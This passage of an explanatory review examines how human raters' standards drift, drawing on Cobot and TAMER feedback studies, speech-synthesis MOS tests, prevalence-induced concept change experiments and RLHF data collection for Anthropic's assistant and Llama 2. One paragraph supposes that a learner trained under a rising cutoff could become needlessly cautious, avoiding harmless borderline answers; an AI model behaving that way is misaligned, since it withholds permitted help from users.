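Unlearning matters mainly because trainers come to reward good behavior less strongly than they did at first. The earliest field evidence of this came from Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chatted by text. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot's nine possible actions, which included introducing two users, starting a topic and staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, or with gestures such as a hug or a spank.

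Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. It learned what its most dedicated trainers liked, even though its average reward fell, which would normally mean it was getting worse. User M gave feedback 594 times and strongly favored "roll calls", a word game in which users announce that they share a feeling. Cobot's learned policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S preferred comments on the social scene, and Cobot's policy for that user chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. Both users gave less feedback as the experiment went on.

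Isbell and colleagues suggest that satisfied users no longer saw a need to reward correct actions or punish occasional mistakes. But tastes also changed in LambdaMOO, where people valued novelty and could grow irritated by a once-popular feature. Users may also have tired of giving feedback. Rewards and punishments both fell, which doesn't look much like the effect of a rising standard, since that should turn some praise into criticism. Less frequent feedback would also harm TAMER less than weaker praise would, because the original version doesn't learn from silence.

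Later experiments tested some of these explanations. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues asked students to give feedback to TAMER programs playing Tetris. Of these students, 27 knew they were teaching and 30 thought they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and a statistical comparison favored no difference by more than four to one. The researchers had mostly expected the teachers to cut back sharply once the program played reasonably well. The result counts against the idea that people taper their feedback mainly because they think their pupil no longer needs it.

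In a second experiment, the researchers set some programs to choose worse moves when their trainer gave feedback less often. Among trainers whose programs learned to play well, those with these programs gave feedback more often than those whose programs always chose the move the program rated best. Tiredness alone wouldn't explain that difference. But the groups had only 10 and 16 people, the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and it didn't appear when the researchers included all trainers.

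Stronger evidence against fatigue comes from experiments too short to tire anyone. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 people to each rate two recordings of programs playing video games. In all three games, people rated a moderately skilled program lower if they had just watched an expert, and higher if they had just watched a beginner. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*. In the dog experiment, however, people who had watched a good dog were no harsher than those who had watched an alright one.

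The contrast effect can explain why a rating falls after a better performance, but it doesn't explain why feedback becomes less frequent. Cobot's users may have been satisfied, bored and tired at once, and their reward records aren't enough to separate these causes.

### Where COACH goes wrong

COACH has its own weakness, which is that it doesn't discount later rewards. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 4 now and 10 one step later, while the right path gives 10 now and nothing later. If a reward one step away is worth a fraction γ of an immediate one, the left path is worth 4 + 10γ and the right path 10, so the left path is better only when γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, the left path is worth 9 and the learner should go right, but COACH values the left path at 14 and learns to go left.

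Whether this matters depends on the feedback:

- *Reward feedback*, as in the example: COACH settles on a policy, but it can be the wrong one.
- *Policy feedback*, the 1 or 0 for correctness: Shah and colleagues say that COACH goes wrong here for the same reason, but they give no separate example. The claim is doubtful for tasks of fixed length, because a policy that is correct at every step earns the most points whether or not later ones count for less.
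- *Advantage feedback*: The paper's summary includes it among the cases where COACH can perform poorly, but the detailed analysis says that COACH should converge, citing MacGlashan and colleagues' argument.

COACH therefore fails most clearly with fixed rewards, not with the changing feedback it was built for. The corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the episode began, so later feedback counts for less.

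Shah and colleagues are also less pessimistic about TAMER than the TurtleBot trials might suggest, because the best action always has the highest advantage. TAMER would therefore choose correctly if its predictions kept up with the changing ratings, but it had difficulty keeping up in their small simulation, which had ten runs per method.

Human feedback may also change in ways that the convergence proofs don't cover, and some of these changes can harm policy-gradient methods too. Ramesh and colleagues simulated a trainer who multiplied a video game's rewards by a factor that started at 1 and shrank as the learner's best score rose. Their learner combined a policy-gradient method with a second network that predicted future rewards.

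When the factor shrank with every new high score, the learner's final score in the game Breakout fell from 24.2 to 4.4 with a linear decline and to 0.3 with an exponential one. The damage varied between games, and the linear decline did no harm in Beam Rider. A single linear reduction halfway through training did no harm in any of the four games.

The baseline argument doesn't protect against this kind of change, because multiplying rewards changes the gaps between them. If two actions earn 2 and 9, multiplying both by 0.1 shrinks the gap from 7 to 0.7. The better action still earns more, but each update moves the learner less toward it. The second network may have added to the damage, since it learned its predictions from earlier, larger rewards, much as TAMER did. Ramesh and colleagues chose the shrinking factors rather than measuring them in people, so the simulation shows what such a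 trainer could do to a learner, but not how often real trainers behave this way.

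## Old speech synthesizers that lost a point when better ones joined the test

Speech researchers have measured how much people's ratings of the same output can change. A speech synthesizer turns text into audio, which researchers can keep for years and play unchanged to new listeners, so a change in the audio can't explain a lower score.

### An absolute score

The usual measure is the *mean opinion score* (MOS), an average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. Listeners rate one recording at a time, and in the version that *TTSDS2* (2025) describes, 1 means "bad" and 5 means "excellent". Engineers originally designed such tests for recorded and transmitted speech, such as telephone calls. They call the format *absolute category rating* because listeners put each recording in a named category instead of comparing it with another. A system that scores 4.1 in one laboratory may not be better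 than one that scores 3.8 in another, because "excellent" can mean different things in different tests.

In the Blizzard Challenge, a competition that began in 2005, teams build synthesizers from the same speech data and listeners rate the results. The organizers publish both the audio and the ratings, so researchers can test old systems again and compare the scores. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best system for each of the older synthesis technologies from the 2013 challenge, added four modern systems based on neural networks, and ran a large new listening test. Listeners rated the modern systems as more natural than the old ones but less natural than a human voice. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

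The three older systems kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant. Listeners may have needed the top of the scale for the modern systems and squeezed the older ones into what was left. The loss of significance is weaker evidence than the one-point drop, because a test can also miss a real difference by chance.

The same three researchers followed up in 2024 with four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 challenge. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the Irish research center where two of them worked, scores depended on the presence of both worse and better systems. MOS behaved like a relative measure, though researchers were using it as an absolute one.

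### Testing only the best

A second set of experiments removed the bad systems instead of adding good ones. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) had collected recordings from 187 systems into one test. Most came from past Blizzard Challenges and a similar competition in voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Some of the "systems" were recordings of real people. Each of 304 listeners rated one recording from every system.

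Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, then ran new tests on roughly the best 50, 25, 12 and 6 percent of these systems. *Range-equalizing bias* is listeners' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of how good the recordings are. Each of the 200 new listeners took part in only one test, so nobody carried over an impression from another test, and all of them heard about the same number of recordings.

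| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall from original score | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original order, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

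The same synthesizer, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, had the largest fall in both of the last two tests. It scored 4.12 among 187 systems, about 3.2 among the best 23 and about 2.8 among the best 11, where it came last. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original rank was unreliable, but the 4.12 was an average of 304 ratings, so chance could explain only a small part of the fall.

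To see how this can happen, imagine listeners who always give the worst system in a test a 1 and the best a 5, and place the rest in proportion:

rating = 1 + 4 × (quality − worst quality) / (best quality − worst quality)

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and three good systems have qualities of 90, 95 and 100. In a test of the full range, listeners rate them 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0, or all 5 if only whole numbers are allowed. In a test of these three alone, listeners rate them 1, 3 and 5.

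Real listeners only partly adjusted their ratings to the range of systems they heard. In the original test, none of them gave a 1 to any of the top 11 systems, but many listeners did when a test included only those 11. Listeners in the smaller test still gave high ratings more often than low ones. They had never heard the bad systems, so they must have already had some idea of what good speech sounds like.

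### A stretch, with some signs of reordering

In the new tests, the systems near the bottom fell furthest, while several of the best rose slightly. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. The scores therefore mainly stretched apart, widening the gaps between good systems. The Blizzard extension looks more like an equal shift, since the older systems all fell by about a point, though the lost difference suggests the gaps between them may also have narrowed.

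The original listeners were native Japanese speakers, while the new ones were native English speakers. This could explain part of the change, because native speakers may notice faulty intonation that others miss. But if the new listeners had simply been stricter, the best systems should have lost points too.

The falling rank correlations could mean that the systems changed order. A related statistic in the paper implies that about 21 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems were in the opposite order in the smallest test, compared with about 9 in the 93-system test. Only two pairs had differed reliably in the original test, and both kept their order, so most of the swaps may have occurred only because the original test couldn't rank such similar systems.

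But that explanation doesn't account for the steady decline. Errors in the original ranking should weaken its match with all four new tests about equally. Instead, the match got worse as the range narrowed, even though each system received more ratings in the smaller tests. With the crudest voices gone, listeners may have begun to judge other qualities, such as rhythm or intonation. Personal taste could also have affected the smallest test, which had only 24 listeners. It's unclear from the evidence whether the rankings changed for a good reason, for a bad reason or by chance.

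### Incomparable scores and finer distinctions

Combining scores from two of these tests can reverse the order of two systems, which is a concern of the inconsistency view. In the original test, the best Blizzard system from 2008 scored 3.63 and the 2011 system scored 4.12. The 2011 system later scored about 2.8, so it would rank below the 2008 system if that later score were compared with the original 3.63.

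Speech researchers face this problem when they train programs that predict MOS, which is much the same job that reward models do. Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, warns that researchers can't simply combine ratings from separate tests into one training set. That is why all 187 systems were put in one test.

Another solution is to convert the ratings into comparisons. The program takes two ratings from the same listener and learns which recording that listener preferred. Cooper reports that this makes predictors less vulnerable to range-equalizing bias and lets researchers combine datasets. If the program uses only the order of the two ratings, the comparisons can conflict only when that order changes.

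The same experiments also give the curriculum view some support, because listeners distinguished good systems better in the narrower tests. Among the top 11 systems, the number of pairs that differed significantly rose from 2 to 25. It was 25 in both the 23-system and 11-system tests, which may mean that listeners had found all the differences they could hear.

The 46-system test found more significant differences than the original, even though it had fewer listeners and fewer ratings per system. It found 17 instead of 2 among the top 11 systems, and 562 instead of 354 among all 46. More data therefore doesn't explain the increase. Larger samples do reveal smaller differences, and *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) found that the number of significant differences in the 2013 Blizzard ratings grew with the number of listeners. The 93-system test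 found fewer differences among its own systems than the original had, 1,823 against 2,400, but it had less than half as many ratings for each system.

Part of the gain may come from the statistics. Cooper and Yamagishi used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each difference when a test compares more pairs. There are 17,391 pairs among 187 systems and only 55 among 11. If they corrected for every pair in each test, the threshold for a difference was about 300 times stricter in the original. They don't say whether they did this or corrected only for the pairs in each subset. The smallest test also had fewer than the 30 listeners that Wester and colleagues recommend, and when a few people give many ratings, their shared quirks can look like real differences between systems.

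Other evidence also suggests that a wide scale hides differences between good systems. In the 187-system test, the best synthesizer from the 2010 Blizzard Challenge was statistically indistinguishable from that year's human recordings. Bailly, André and colleagues, in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, report the same saturation for current systems when listeners rate isolated sentences. Listeners still find weaknesses in synthetic speech when they compare versions of the same sentence in detail. Cooper and Yamagishi describe comparing two systems as the extreme case of narrowing the range.

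Training on the newer ratings can also improve automatic predictors in ways that the older ratings can't. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) asked teams to predict ratings from the narrower tests, using 1,000 recordings from the top 46 systems. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) notes that several entries beat the organizers' own predictor, but the entries overall did significantly worse than the original human ratings. One entry, described in *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024), made better predictions when its training data included ratings from a narrow, high-quality test. The paper warns that a predictor trained without accounting for range-equalizing bias may underestimate high-quality speech.

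### Holding the scale still

ADAPT recommends MUSHRA until researchers develop something better. In this test, listeners rate several versions of a recording together, including a high-quality reference and at least one low-quality anchor. But Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of other recordings, even though the anchors stayed the same.

Speech synthesis also lacks a standard low-quality anchor. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, say that MUSHRA-style tests of synthesizers are therefore relative, much like MOS. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), which drew on 471 listeners, found that using a human recording as the reference unfairly lowers the scores of systems that sound better than the recording.

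The Blizzard organizers included two benchmark synthesizers every year. One of them, Festival, stayed the same, but it had to use the voice in that year's data. Cooper and Yamagishi put the yearly versions in a single test, and the scores varied, partly because listeners liked some voices more than others. An anchor therefore has to be the same recording in every test, not just the same program.

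Including a wide range of quality in a test may help. *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025) describes a test that presented recordings in groups of five, each mixing good and bad ones, to reduce range-equalizing bias. In *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), an ordinary five-point test ranked three audio systems in the same order as two MUSHRA-style tests, with only slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suggest that raters used the scale consistently because training had shown them the expected range and because the test included an example of both the anchor and the reference. However, the three systems were easy to tell apart. When systems are close in quality, including bad examples could leave listeners too little of the scale to separate the good ones.

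### Opinions over the years

The order of systems can stay nearly the same when they differ widely in quality. Cooper and Yamagishi compared scores from the 2021 test with those from the original competitions, the earliest held in 2008. Within each set of systems, old and new scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.99. But the scores themselves had typically moved by 0.66 points for the 2010 Blizzard Challenge and 0.77 for the 2018 voice conversion challenge.

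The change of listeners alone probably doesn't explain these score shifts. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier study that ran the same listening test on five days with five different groups and got similar results each time. The mix of systems is a more likely cause, though the original tests also differed from the new one in other ways.

Scores for Tacotron 2, a modern synthesizer, seem to have fallen in a similar way. It scored 4.53 in 2018, when its developers described its speech as close to human quality. In other researchers' tests, it scored 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that newer and better competitors may have narrowed the range without anyone intending it. They also caution that the listeners, sentences and training data differed, and that such scores aren't directly comparable. The scales may not match either. In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland,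 Mehta and colleagues (2023) found that most papers from two speech conferences in 2021 and 2022 didn't report the scale's labels, its increments or the instructions to listeners.

None of these results shows one person's expectations rising, because the listeners in the narrower tests were new. They gave lower scores because of what else they heard, or because they differed from the original listeners. Scores could fall in AI training for the same reasons, without any rater becoming more demanding. If a developer hired new raters halfway through a project and showed them only the improved model's answers, those raters might mark down an answer that the first group had praised.

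Nobody used the ratings to train the synthesizers, so the tests can't show whether a model trained on such ratings would gain more from the finer distinctions than it would lose from the change in scores.

Individual raters' behavior also changes over time. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, identified these changes as one of two important sources of variation in speech ratings, along with the choice of raters for each test. The usual margins of error don't include either source. Giving each rater fewer recordings made the results significantly more reproducible at no extra cost.

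## Observers who found more faults as faults became rare

The speech tests compared different groups of listeners, but Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) followed the same people through hundreds of judgments while changing the mix of things they judged (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*).

In the first study, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 colored dots, one at a time, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and remained there.

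The researchers compared the first 200 answers with the last 200. The group with a steady mix judged each shade at the end much as it had at the beginning. The group that saw fewer blue dots answered "blue" for some purplish dots it would have rejected earlier. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare.

Two further studies tested more complex judgments. In one, 48 students decided whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, on the same schedule as the dots, the students began to see more neutral faces as threats. In the other, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first, the proposals were split equally among clearly unethical, ambiguous and fine. After proposal 96, the unethical share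 fell in steps to about 4%, and the students began to reject ambiguous proposals more often. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reactions.

The ethics study most resembles rating a language model's output, because the students read a text and decided whether it was acceptable. If unethical proposals count as faults, the students' standard rose as faults became rarer.

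### Attempts to stop the shift

Levari and colleagues repeated the dot study with four variations. In the first, they told participants that blue dots would definitely become less common, but the shift still occurred.

Next, the researchers asked some participants to judge a dot the same way each time they saw it, and told some of these participants that the five most consistent people in the study would get a $10 bonus. In a statistical model, the shift relative to the steady group was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. So the instruction alone didn't help, but the shift was about 30% smaller with the instruction and the bonus than with no instruction. Most participants had little chance of winning, so a larger or more certain payment might have reduced the shift further.

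In the third version, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once, and participants' judgments shifted about as much as when the share fell gradually. In the fourth, the share rose from 6% to 50%, and participants became less willing to call a dot blue. Tiredness and practice do not easily explain this reversal, because they should have pushed people the same way in both cases.

### How a cutoff can move

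Participants were still more likely to call a dot blue the bluer it was, but they seem to have moved their cutoff between "not blue" and "blue".

One explanation for the shift is range-frequency theory, proposed by the psychologist Allen Parducci in 1965. In this theory, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest they have seen, and partly by its rank among recent items. When blue dots become rare, an in-between dot ranks among the bluest of the recent dots, even though the range hasn't changed.

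The same process would apply to the quality of answers. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10, and answers below 5 are bad. At first half the answers are bad, and later only 6% are. Quality is evenly spread within the bad group and within the good group. A rater averages two percentages for each answer, how far up the quality range it falls and how many recent answers it beats, and approves the answer if the average is above 50.

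| Quality of answer | Place in range | Answers beaten, early | Result, early | Answers beaten, late | Result, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40% | 40, rejected | 5% | 22, rejected |
| 6 | 60 | 60% | 60, approved | 25% | 42, rejected |
| 8 | 80 | 80% | 80, approved | 62% | 71, approved |

The rater's rule stays the same, but as bad answers become rare, the quality needed to pass rises from 5 to about 6.5. The answer of quality 6, which passed when bad answers were common, now fails.

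*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a test of this theory that Levari published in 2022. When blue dots became rare, Levari also extended the blue end of the range, so that the in-between dots kept their relative position. This reduced or removed the shift. The theory also fits the size and timing of the shift in two experiments described in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. But in a separate task where people only rated how similar colors were, their ratings also changed with the mix. The shift may therefore come partly from a stretch in how far apart things seem, as well as from a change in where people put the cutoff.

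### What a learner would get from such labels

Applying these findings to AI training is an inference. Nobody trained a learner on the participants' answers, and the dots and proposals didn't change in response to them.

In the example, an answer of quality 6 written late in training gets the same rejection as an answer of quality 2. That rejection conflicts with any stored approval of an equally good answer.

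The rejection rate also understates the learner's progress. The share of bad answers has fallen from 50% to 6%, but the rater still rejects about 35%. Even if the learner stopped writing bad answers, a rater who remembered the old range would reject about a third. A rater who forgot it and used the whole scale for the remaining answers, as the speech listeners partly did, would reject half again. A rater who looks for faults may therefore never report that they are gone. Levari and colleagues suggest that organizations working to reduce social problems may fail to recognize their own success for the same reason.

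The moved cutoff might still help the learner by preventing saturation, since 94% of its answers would pass under the old one. But this helps only if an 8 is better than a 6 in a way that matters. If the rater is looking for dangerous advice, the borderline answers may be harmless, and the learner could become needlessly cautious by avoiding them.

A developer who raises a cutoff openly can correct the stored labels. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) gives the example of a rule that first flags amounts above 5,000 and later those above 3,000. Only the labels of records between the two thresholds can change, so only those records need checking. In the rater's case, these would be the answers between 5 and 6.5. But if a rater's cutoff moves unnoticed, there is no record of the old and new values.

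Repeated items can reveal whether an annotator's standard has shifted. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites Levari and colleagues' work as a reason to expect annotators to gradually find more phrases annoying, since annoying ones were rare, and it used hidden repeats to test for this. Annotators can also differ widely from one another. In another of the paper's tasks, four people looked for straw-man arguments in the same 151 items, and their counts ranged from 7 to 42.

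### When raters learn whether they were right

Levari and colleagues' participants never found out whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot study with and without this feedback. They analyzed the answers of 51 people, who each judged 600 dots in each condition. After the first 200 dots, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%.

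Without feedback, people again called more in-between dots blue. When they learned after every answer whether it was right, they instead called fewer dots blue and rejected some of the bluest. Their ability to tell the two halves of the range apart stayed largely the same in both conditions, which supports the idea that their cutoff for blue had moved.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people responded to different clues depending on whether they got feedback. Without feedback, they could notice only that they were saying "not blue" more often. They may have concluded that they had become too strict about what counted as blue, and compensated. With feedback, they could see that most of their mistakes were now false alarms, because most dots weren't blue, so they became more reluctant to say "blue".

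Feedback can also have an effect after it stops. In a second experiment, people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback widened the category when examples of it became rare, but those who had already completed a round with feedback did not.

In many real tasks, the more familiar problem is that people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. People were much less ready to report a target when targets were rare, and feedback after each answer strengthened this reluctance. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high, but the direction was consistent.

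Results for medical images fall somewhere between those for colored dots and luggage scans. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for cancerous blood cells. When these cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, but neither group's cutoff moved reliably without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested judgments of skin lesions and found at most a weak widening of the category without feedback.

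The blood-cell paper concludes that the widening is robust when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear reference for what counts as a target. All three conditions would usually apply to someone rating the tone of a chatbot's answers, but not to someone checking arithmetic, who might be more likely to miss the few remaining errors than to invent new ones.

Developers could influence both tendencies by mixing in items with known answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels and either 20% or 50% of the images that came with feedback. Labelers missed fewer cancerous cells when the feedback images were 50% cancerous. Correcting the labels statistically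 helped further, and image-recognition models trained on the corrected labels also became more reliable. Choosing the items with known answers is therefore a way of setting the cutoff, and developers could set it wrongly.

Adding more raters won't necessarily help, because the same conditions can move all their cutoffs together. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven people missed even more. If each rater is more likely to be wrong than right about an item, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong.

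### Other domains, ages and kinds of rater

Most of Levari and colleagues' participants were students aged about 20. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues found that older adults' judgments of both colors and ethics shifted less than younger adults' did. Using a computer model, they attributed part of the difference to older people's tendency to repeat their previous responses, so a rater whose judgments shift less isn't necessarily paying closer attention to the standard.

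The effect may also depend on what people judge. Albrecht and Spektor report that it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and suggest that social expectations play a part. The contrast may be less sharp, though, because one of the studies they cite found that young men's judgments did shift when muscular bodies, rather than thin ones, became more or less common.

Automatic raters may shift in the opposite direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare. The network then recognized all examples of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. Training had rewarded it for making few errors overall, which favors the common answer. The network was far simpler than the language models that now grade other models, so the result doesn't show how they would behave,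 but it is a reason not to assume they share the human tendency.

### Ripe fruit and tumors

Whether a cutoff should move depends on what is being judged. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a radiologist who sees fewer tumors should not start to count other things as tumors.

The shopper wants the best fruit available and so has reason to compare each piece with the others, but the radiologist is judging whether a patient needs treatment, which doesn't depend on other patients' scans. Some ratings of AI are like the shopper's choice, such as whether a draft of a letter is good enough to send when better drafts are easy to get. Others are like the radiologist's, such as whether an answer gives a dangerous dose of a drug.

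Levari and colleagues write that in all seven studies the concepts changed when they should not have. This claim is most convincing for the participants they asked to be consistent. The others only had to say what looked blue, threatening or unethical, and the researchers acknowledge that these questions have no objectively correct answers.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply independent evidence, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. Coyne doesn't discuss moving cutoffs, but the three roles lead to different conclusions about them.

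In AI training, the right cutoff is the designers' own. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. If a rater's cutoff moves and the designers' doesn't, the rater has made an error, and the designers can overrule it. If the designers have decided to ask for more, keeping the old cutoff would be the error. They can check by comparing the rater's labels with their own, but they may be reading the same improved outputs, so their cutoff could drift too. Outputs they labeled at the start would help them notice.

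If the question is factual, such as whether a dose is correct, it is a mistake for raters to become stricter merely because errors have become rare. A rater who can't investigate further should instead be slower to call a suspicious answer faulty, unless missing a fault would be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose a suspicious phrase appears in 60% of faulty answers and 30% of sound ones. When half of all answers are faulty, an answer with that phrase has a 67% chance of being faulty. When only 6% are, the chance is 11%. But if a rater becomes stricter because they have learned to recognize a real error, the new label corrects the old one. Raters also discover new criteria while grading, which can look the same in the ratings as a reaction to rarer errors.

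Raters can also provide evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. In that case, the raters' cutoff should move only if the community's has. A rater who has read thousands of polished answers may no longer be typical of the public. But the public may also expect more as it uses better systems. Asking a fresh sample of people would help separate these possibilities.

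Coyne compares raters in this role to a small legislature, a representative group whose decisions bind developers even when the developers disagree. The group has no outside standard to match, so a change in its cutoff isn't necessarily an error. A legislature's new decision replaces its old one, which suggests that developers should replace the group's earlier labels rather than average them with later ones. But Levari and colleagues' participants shifted their judgments even when they were trying not to, and an unintended change is a weak basis for a binding decision. Developers could show the group its earlier and later verdicts on the same answer and ask which it stands by.

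InstructGPT's raters were instructed to judge whether an answer was "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that instruction doesn't specify which role the raters have. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities and choosing the role that suits each. Developers could then keep the cutoff for factual accuracy fixed while letting the cutoff for style rise.

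## Language models trained on human labels from successive rounds

Developers of language models usually ask people to judge the model's newest answers, so raters see fewer bad answers in each round of labeling as the model improves. Levari and colleagues created the same condition on a schedule by changing the mix of dots and proposals, and this moved people's cutoffs.

### New labels for each new model

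Anthropic described an early version of this process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained an assistant to score well on it. They then had the crowdworkers chat with the new assistant, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained another reward model and assistant. In the last stage of the project, they did this about once a week for five weeks.

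A reward model needs new comparisons because it is unreliable on replies unlike those it was trained on. The first comparisons were between replies from a weak assistant, so they included few excellent replies and taught the reward model little about what separates an excellent reply from a good one.

To test whether later comparisons helped, the researchers trained two assistants on equal amounts of data. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage. The second learned from about 15,000 from each of three stages: the first, a middle one in which a reward model picked the best of several attempts at each reply, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. If mixing labels from different periods did any harm, the better examples outweighed it. But the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality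 probably improved, so better judgment may also have helped. The researchers didn't train an assistant on only the latest comparisons, which would have shown whether the old ones were still useful.

Meta used a similar process for the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches totaling 1.4 million comparisons. Before training each new version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the answers it scores change. Meta also kept the earlier batches, but these were much smaller, and the first seven make up only 20% of the total.

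As the model improved, annotators less often rated one answer "significantly better" than the other, and more often rated it only negligibly better or said they were unsure. Meta also asked annotators to begin with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones. This curriculum makes the task harder without changing the rater's standard, so nobody has to judge an old answer differently. Hard prompts can expose differences between models that both handle easy prompts well, but Meta's annotators still reported more close calls.

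Much less is public about recent models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found details of how Meta used preference data for Llama 2 but none in Meta's follow-up work. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers still want comparisons of answers from their current family of models. They spend the first weeks of a labeling contract on calibration and expect to discard more of the early batches than later ones because of quality problems. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

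### How pooled scores can reverse two answers

Suppose a developer collects scores instead of comparisons. In round one, the model writes answers of quality 4 and 6, and the rater's standard is 5. By round two, it writes answers of quality 7 and 9, and the standard has risen to 8.

| Round | Standard | Quality of answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| One | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Two | 8 | 7 | −1 |
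| Two | 8 | 9 | +1 |

Within each round, the better answer gets the higher rating. But a reward model that reproduces all four ratings will score the 6 at +1 and the 7 at −1, so it ranks the worse answer higher. It will also give the 6 and the 9 the same score.

Training on this reward model can make the policy worse. Suppose the policy writes a 7 in 60% of cases, a 6 in 30% and a 9 in 10%, for an average quality of 6.9. The reward model gives 7s a lower reward than 6s and 9s, which it rewards equally. If the policy stops writing 7s and still writes three 6s for every 9, its average quality falls to 6.75. TAMER unlearned a behavior in much the same way, by comparing predictions it had learned under different standards.

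The reversal depends on how closely the reward model fits the ratings. A straight line through the four points rises by 0.31 points of rating per point of quality, compared with 1 within each round. The line would rank all four answers correctly but shrink the gaps between them to less than a third of their true size. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, and they must estimate quality from the text.

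Comparisons avoid the contradiction, because an equal shift cancels out. A reward model trained on them typically assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the scores matters. In the example, the comparisons show only that the 6 beats the 4 and the 9 beats the 7.

But comparisons within each round don't show how answers from different rounds compare. A reward model could give scores of 1 and 3 to the first pair and 0 and 2 to the second. It would fit both comparisons and still score the 6 above the 9. In practice, whatever makes a 9 better than a 7 often makes a 7 better than a 6, so a reward model may still rank the answers correctly. Comparing old and new answers directly is safer. Anthropic made such comparisons possible by deploying several versions of its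 assistant at once, including versions from different rounds.

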